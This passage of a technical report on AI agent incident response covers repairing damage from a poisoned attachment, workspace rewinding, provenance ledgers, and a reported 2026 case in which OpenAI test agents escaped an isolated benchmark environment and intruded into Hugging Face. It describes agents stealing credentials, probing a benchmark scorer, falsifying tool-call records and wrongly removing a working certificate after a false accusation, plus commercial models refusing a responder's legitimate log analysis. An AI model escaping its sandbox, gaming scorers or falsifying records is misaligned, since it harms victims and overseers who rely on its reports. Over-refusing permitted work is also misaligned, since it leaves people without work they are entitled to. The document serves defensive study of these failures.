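Repair begins with removing the source of the damage. If the company restores the bank details but leaves the attachment in the mailbox, the next task may read the attachment and change the details again. *PropGuard* (2026), a design for groups of cooperating agents, also starts at the source. It finds the agent where the contamination entered, cleans that agent's memory or tool output, and generates a new reply. The other agents then repeat their work from the clean reply. The billing agent could safely redo its summary this way, but repeating a charge or an email would duplicate it.

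The agent's memory needs particular care because it may still hold a summary of the attachment after somebody has deleted the original. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends rebuilding memories and search indexes from records whose origin is known. Restoring a whole memory database from a backup is riskier, since the backup may already contain the false entry. Research offers the company little guidance here. Chen and colleagues reviewed 50 papers and found the field fairly mature on attacks but weak on the integrity of persistent memory and on revoking an agent's capabilities.

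The company has to correct the bank details before it sends the customer's new refund, but it can ask to recall the first payment at once because the bank already has that payment's reference. When a task is aborted, by contrast, the harness usually compensates for the last step first. After an incident, other work may read the damaged data at any moment, so the company should lock the bank details until it has restored them.

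A hasty compensation can make things worse. Suppose the company uses the context rule, treats the charge as damaged and refunds 120.00 euros by bank transfer before it has repaired the details. The money goes to the attacker. The charge was correct, and the company has now lost 180.00 euros instead of 60.00. A simple rule prevents this. A repair *r* may run only if it depends on nothing that is still damaged:

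*Dep*(*r*) ∩ *D*ₒₚₑₙ = ∅

*D*ₒₚₑₙ contains the parts of the damage set that nobody has yet repaired or cleared. The harness can check the rule automatically from the repair's dependency links.

Repairs can also do harm when the outcome of the original call is unknown. If the company sends a correction for call 9 without checking whether the original email arrived, the supplier may first learn about the customer's account from the correction. If the company pays the refund again while the recall is still open, it should record that it has accepted the risk of losing the first payment.

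Recovery often has more than one acceptable end state. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats recovery as choosing both a safe state and the steps to reach it. The company could reverse the whole task and start again, or keep the charge and repair only the rest. Both would leave the accounts correct, but the customer would probably prefer a single charge to a charge, a refund and a second charge.

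### Letting an agent repair the damage

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about asking the billing agent to repair its own damage. In the paper's experiments, agents finished or inherited correct work and were then falsely accused of having caused a later problem. The evidence that would refute the accusation was in a system the agents could not reach, but their files contained enough to justify keeping the work. The right response was therefore to leave the work alone and ask for the missing facts.

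Across 365 tasks and 14 models, agents often damaged work that was correct, and the worst model did so in up to 60.06% of runs. In one task, a manager blamed a working website certificate for a fault. The agent found no replacement and recognised that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway. The task's test simulates 60 connections, which all succeed with the certificate in place and all fail without it.

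Weaker models tended to confess and then make a harmful change, while stronger models often found evidence supporting their work but damaged it anyway. Agents were also more likely to damage work they had just finished than work with saved evidence, which is another reason to give them the ledger's records. A rule about evidence reduced false confessions, and a gate in the harness reduced the harm by 74%. That gate relied on signals from the benchmark, so a company's gate may perform worse.

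An over-broad damage set creates the same situation. If an employee tells the agent that all seven calls were wrong when only four were, the agent may well refund a correct charge and reopen a paid invoice. The instruction should list the calls that the investigation confirmed were wrong, with the evidence for each. The harness should then permit repairs only for those calls, and a person should approve any repair that moves money.

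### Rewinding the agent's workspace

If the damage is limited to files, the company may be able to return the agent to an earlier point. *AgentRewind* saves the agent's context and working folder before each model decision. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. *AgentRewind* then restores the context and files together, adds the note to the context, and lets the agent continue.

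The researchers tested this on 82 engineering tasks with GPT-5.4. The success rate rose from 62.2% to 87.8%. They also took 50 runs that had already failed and continued each one with and without rewinding. Rewinding rescued 30% of them, compared with 8% when the agent simply tried a different approach from where it was. Leaving out part of the method had large effects:

| Method | Tasks completed |
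|---|---|
| Rewind files and context, with a note | 87.8% |
| Rewind the files but not the context | 65.9% |
| Continue without rewinding | 62.2% |
| Rewind both, without a note | 51.2% |
| Rewind the context but not the files | 43.9% |

Restoring only the conversation was worse than not rewinding at all, probably because the agent then works from a description of files that no longer matches them. Responders who reset an agent's conversation after an incident should therefore also restore its workspace to the same moment.

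One case shows why restoring an exact copy is better than repairing the damage later. An agent had to preserve six deliberately faulty test files, but it ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote them. An agent that continued after the mistake created new faulty files, but they did not match the originals. Under another strategy, the agent restarted the task 26 times and lost its correct repairs each time. The rewinding agent went back to the step before the mistake, kept its earlier repairs and completed the task.

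These agents also had help that an incident responder lacks, because a checking program reported the first unmet requirement after every attempt. A poisoned attachment produces no such message, and the agent may consider the task a success.

Rewinding cannot undo anything outside the workspace, such as network requests or changes in other services. This limit applies to both *AgentRewind* and *L3M*, which restores files from an undo journal. In the billing example, rewinding to before call 3 would remove the attachment, the summary and any record of the charge from the agent's context, but it would not refund the customer. The agent could then charge the card again unless the harness found the earlier intent in the ledger and blocked it.

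The agent writes the note after reading the attachment, so the note could carry the false account number back into the clean context. After an attack, a person or the harness should write it from confirmed findings. The ledger has to be outside the workspace, because a rewind deletes files created after the checkpoint. *L3M* correctly preserves its own log during a rewind. It adds a marker for the rewind and keeps everything that came before, so an investigator can still read the abandoned steps.

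### Verifying the repair

After the repairs, the investigator repeats the forward search from call 3. The new result may include more calls, because other tasks may have read the bank details during the investigation. The investigator must record whether each call in the result was repaired, cleared or accepted as a loss.

The company then reconciles the ledger with records from the payment provider, the bank and the mail provider for the whole period since the attachment arrived. It should find one charge of 120.00 euros, one refund to the customer, and the first refund marked as recalled or lost. It should also confirm the restored bank details by calling the customer on a phone number that was on file before the incident, since an attacker who can send a false letter may also have changed the contact details.

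Before the agent resumes work, engineers can give the same attachment to a test copy of the agent and see whether it still changes the account. They need to run the test several times, because the agent may leave the account unchanged once by chance. If the agent still accepts the false notice, the company can require a person to approve every change of bank details, and release the paused deliveries one at a time after checking that none of them depends on the attachment.

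## What investigations and experiments show about agent records

The billing company in the poisoned-attachment example had a single ledger and knew whose agent had acted. Real investigators may know much less at first. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The two companies investigated separately for days before discovering they were looking at the same incident.

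### Two investigations of one intrusion

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, in an environment that OpenAI meant to isolate from the internet. They found a way out and compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was the first public account of the OpenAI agent's attack on the company. Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline, which Schneier quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI published its own technical report and invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which both study risks from AI, to examine its records for six days. Their findings are in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

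Each group had a different part of the evidence:

| Holder | Records | What these records did not show |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own server logs, and some agent logs recovered from an outside machine | At first, which model was behind the agents |
| OpenAI | Agent transcripts with written reasoning, the agents' messages to each other, monitoring alerts, and files from an outside storage account | That Hugging Face had already found the same intrusion |
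| METR and Redwood researchers | Copies of about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files | The exact time of each action, and most events after 13 July |

The companies learned about the incident in this order:

| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | | After another alert, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal package server, and take it offline |
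| 7 July | | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 13 July | Cuts off the intruders' access | |
| 16 July | Discloses an intrusion by AI agents, model unknown | |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the incident affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | | A new alert leads to another ExploitGym run, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the stolen credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
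| 21 July | | Discloses its agents' involvement |

OpenAI's responders found the credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had used, and contacted Hugging Face, which had found the same credentials. This first link meant the two companies might be investigating the same incident, but two unrelated attackers could also have used the same leaked credentials. The evidence for a single incident became much stronger when Hugging Face reported that its own investigation had also found the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

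This match depended on both companies keeping exact identifiers. Companies can save time by exchanging details such as server names early, because a name that means little to an outsider may be one its owner recognises.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Responders found in June that agents were using the package server as a message board, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or why its messages mattered. OpenAI now plans clearer escalation rules and wider monitoring. It also estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though it made this estimate in hindsight, knowing what such an incident looks like.

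The gap was much longer in an incident at an Australian government portal, where the access occurred on 18 June 2026 and notification followed 12 weeks later, on 10 September. These dates alone do not explain the delay. Detecting an intrusion, investigating it and deciding whom to notify can all take time, so an incident record should date each step separately.

### How Hugging Face found the affected systems

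One command caused the damage in the PocketOS incident, whereas Hugging Face had to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, which it grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The actions took place between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, an average of nearly three a minute.

Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside machine while it was stopping the intrusion. It extracted the agents' commands from these logs, which helped show what the agents had tried, and matched them with records from its own servers, which helped show what had happened on its side. A victim cannot count on finding an intruder's logs, so its own servers need to record enough to identify the affected data.

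At one minute per action, a person would need about 293 hours to read the whole list. Hugging Face used AI agents to build the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoy activity. It says this took hours instead of the usual days, but gives no measured comparison. The estimate covers the analysis, not the time needed to stop the intrusion.

Commercial models at first blocked Hugging Face's analysis of the logs because their safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company. A team that plans to analyse its ledger with a model should therefore test the model on realistic attack records before an incident.

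On 16 July, Hugging Face was still investigating whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. According to the later timeline that Schneier quotes, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to the benchmark tasks. The agents also read some operational records about search queries.

OpenAI counted 41 production machines on which its agents had run code. Output the agents had saved from these machines helped confirm the number. OpenAI also found that the agents had downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts support each other, but they are not fully independent, because Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's account.

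### What stayed uncertain

The accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face inferred from its evidence that they wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most were more interested in how the benchmark's scoring program worked.

The researchers used a model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89. It classified the scorer as the main motive in about 60% of cases and solutions or other attempts in about 30%. The researchers had no time to inspect these classifications closely, and the agents' reasoning is their own account of their motives. Even so, the disagreement shows that inferring a purpose from actions alone is risky. A responder who assumes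 that an intruder wants one kind of file may check the others too late.

The researchers also tested how complete their transcripts were by taking 100 random messages that agents had sent each other and looking for the action that produced each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. But most transcripts had small gaps, partly because the agents' environments had been reset, so the researchers put their coverage of message board activity at a little over 90%.

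This is close to the action coverage rate that Nian and colleagues proposed. The calculation was possible because the messages were stored separately from the transcripts, much as a payment provider's list is separate from a company's ledger. The estimate is based on only 100 messages, so it has a margin of error of several percentage points. It also doesn't cover messages that the agents exchanged elsewhere.

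Several other gaps would have been cheap to prevent:

| Gap | What the researchers had to do | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The transcripts had no times for individual actions | Estimate the times, then check the method against exact times for 20 tool calls | A time in every intent and result record |
| OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, after agents had gained extensive access to its systems | Look for deletions, without being able to rule them out | An earlier copy, or a hash saved with an outside party |
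| Parts of some transcripts had disappeared | Treat their account as incomplete | Storage outside the agent's environment |

The researchers found no case in which an agent had successfully deleted or edited a message, and thought it unlikely that such changes had materially altered the evidence.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers had AI agents do most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers checked what they could by hand but expected some errors to remain.

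The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol for this work, and versions of the same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. A company investigating its own agent should, if possible, use a different model and have people check the passages that the main conclusions depend on.

### Who writes the ledger

Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents falsified some tool-call records in about 7% of the transcripts. In every detected case, the agents did so as a small and obvious test.

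OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs or to different kinds of damage. A log that was never edited can still contain a false output if the output was already false when it was recorded. Hash chains and outside commitments do not help in that case, because they preserve the false entry.

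The program that writes the ledger therefore has to run where the agent cannot change it and also use evidence from outside the agent's environment, such as the payment provider's reply to the gateway. If a script in the agent's workspace reports that the charge succeeded, the ledger should label this as a report from the workspace.

In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents tried to deceive an automated scorer. If a company uses the same record to grade an agent and to investigate it, the agent may learn to produce entries that earn a good grade. A separate record from the service the agent acted on gives the company something to compare those entries with.

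### Searching structured fields

Investigators also need to find the right entries quickly. In the test of the Agent Flight Recorder's named fields on planted failures, Bindschaedler and colleagues measured *precision*, the share of returned entries that are relevant:

| Question | Text search | Lookup on named fields |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy check evaluated the harmful action? | 0.013 | 1.0 |
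| Did another agent delegate the action? | 0.077 | 1.0 |
| Which entry shows the staging environment? | 0.5 | 1.0 |

At 30 seconds per entry, an investigator would need about 40 minutes to review the 79 text matches for the policy check. The plain log also did not link events, so a text search could not reconstruct the chain from a poisoned document to the harmful action.

The comparison is biased towards the named fields because the text search for policy checks used general words such as "guardrail", while the field lookup was for one particular rule. An investigator who knew the rule's name could have searched the text for it and might have found far fewer irrelevant entries.

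Plain JSON was a weak baseline. Bindschaedler and colleagues also acknowledge that they ran each scenario only once and did not test with independent responders or on real incidents. They attribute part of the improvement to the search software.

### Linking an agent's claims to evidence

Agents often finish with a statement such as "all tests passed" or "invoice settled". *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, August 2026) presents a system that helps a reviewer trace such a claim back to the work behind it. Despite its name, the system is a review tool built on recorded events.

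It works in three layers:

1. **Trace records** contain the messages, tool calls, results and files from the session. An ordinary program extracts them by fixed rules and keeps a copy of the original transcript.
2. **Evidence nodes** group closely related records, such as a command and its output. Files, tables and plots have their own nodes.
3. **Workflow nodes** group this evidence into phases, such as inspecting data, making a change, checking it and stating a conclusion.

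A model builds the upper two layers and adds labelled links. For example, a command *produces* a table, a test *checks* a change, and a result *supports* a claim. A reviewer can follow the links back from the final claim and open the original records.

Kim and colleagues demonstrated LEDGER on two Codex sessions. In one, the agent analysed hourly air-quality measurements. Its first script failed because an optional software package was missing. The graph connected the final report to the failed run, the repair, the successful rerun and the resulting tables, so a reviewer could see how the agent had reached its conclusion.

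In the other session, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked up how similar functions handle missing nodes, added a safeguard and wrote another test. In its final message, the agent mentioned only one successful test run. The session's graph showed which test covered the main function and which covered the safeguard.

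These examples show that the method can produce a useful graph, but Kim and colleagues did not measure how accurate the links were or whether reviewers found more errors with them. They say that the upper layers may be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and recommend studies that build the graph repeatedly from the same session. They treat the graph as an aid, and the dashboard keeps the original records visible so that reviewers can check the graph against them.

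For the billing agent, a graph might link "invoice settled" to result records R-417 and R-418. A reviewer who opens R-417 would see that the charge is still waiting for the bank's confirmation, so the claim came too early. The evidence is the provider's reply, which the link helps the reviewer find.

### Summaries that can answer later questions

A company may also need to check thousands of old tasks against a new rule. Rereading every transcript for every rule takes a lot of computing. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, October 2026) tested a method that uses less. A *writer* model reads each transcript once, without knowing the future rules, and writes a factual summary. A *reader* model then checks each new rule against the summary alone. The researchers call these summaries ledgers, although a model writes them after the tasks are finished.

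The 900 transcripts came from three public benchmarks of agents doing office, customer service and technical support tasks. The rules ranged from simple bans, such as "do not complete a purchase", to rules that combined several facts, such as "do not email anyone whom the user did not mention". Scripts determined the correct answers from the tool results. Both the writer and the reader were a small model with 12 billion parameters.

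The main measure was AUC, the probability that the reader finds a randomly chosen violation more suspicious than a randomly chosen compliant task. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect reader gets 1. On the office benchmark's rules that combine several facts, the results were:

| What the model read | AUC |
|---|---|
| Prose summary, 12-billion-parameter reader | 0.777 |
| Full transcript, same reader | 0.706 |
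| Full transcript, 31-billion-parameter reader | 0.713 |
| Summary with fixed sections, 12-billion-parameter reader | 0.705 |

The prose summaries were significantly more accurate than rereading with the same model on four of eight sets of rules, with no significant difference on the other four. The summaries may help because relevant actions are easier to find in a short text. When the researchers asked the rereading model to list the relevant actions first, its AUC on the combined rules rose to 0.772, close to the summaries' 0.780 in that comparison. Better instructions can therefore remove much of the summaries' advantage in accuracy.

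The saving in computing is more robust. Rereading a transcript from the office benchmark takes about 30,100 tokens per rule. Checking a summary takes about 2,100, after a single cost of about 31,900 for writing it. The summary becomes cheaper when the number of rules *k* satisfies

*k* > 31,900 / (30,100 − 2,100) ≈ 1.1

The summary therefore uses fewer tokens than rereading from the second rule onwards. For eight rules, the summary takes about 49,000 tokens in total and rereading takes about 241,000, nearly five times as many.

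Nagarajan and colleagues also found that summaries can omit evidence from long tool outputs, details of messages, or who took each action. The larger model reading full transcripts did better on rules that required counting orders or adding up amounts. For some simple bans, a program that extracted tool calls by fixed rules did better than every model, so a company should use such a program for rules about one action.

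### Keeping summaries apart from first-hand records

A summary of the billing task might mention a charge of 120.00 euros but omit the 142.80 that the agent first proposed. If the company later looks for tasks in which the agent added VAT twice, it will miss this one. The intent record still contains the original proposal. The company should therefore choose a method according to how the record came about:

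| Record | Who writes it | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Intent or result record | The harness or gateway, as the call runs | Evidence of what the agent proposed and what came back |
| Claim-to-evidence graph | A model, from the recorded events | Finding the entries behind a claim |
| Reusable summary | A model, from the transcript | Screening many tasks against a new rule |

Every graph or summary should include the name of the model that produced it, the time it was written and links to its source records. If an engineer improves the summarizer, the company can then create new summaries without losing the old ones. A summary should never replace the record, and a person should open the source before accusing somebody or reversing a charge based on a summary.

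A summary also inherits errors from its source. The scripts in *Write Once, Check Many* treated successful tool results as true. If an agent had falsified a result, both the summary and the supposedly correct answer would have repeated the falsehood.

### From better searches to faster containment

Researchers have measured recording overhead more thoroughly than they have measured how much records help responders. The delays measured for the Flight Recorder and Aegis are negligible compared with a model's response time. There is reasonable evidence that structured fields improve some searches and that summaries reduce the work of repeated checks.

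The query test, LEDGER and *Write Once, Check Many* did not measure whether better records help responders stop an incident sooner or repair the damage more accurately. The Hugging Face case involved real responders, but nobody handled the same intrusion with poorer records, so the benefit of better ones cannot be calculated. The investigation also began after the company had detected the intrusion.

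A controlled exercise could fill this gap. Two groups of responders would handle the same simulated incident, one using ordinary logs and the other using a provenance ledger. Researchers would measure how long each person took to stop the harmful calls, how many affected calls they missed and how many correct actions they wrongly reversed. If response times typically vary by a factor of about two in either direction, an exercise with 20 to 25 people in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a ledger that halves them.

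The exercise should begin with the first alert and include the decision to stop the agent. OpenAI's responders traced the 27 June alert to the right evaluation, but the run continued.
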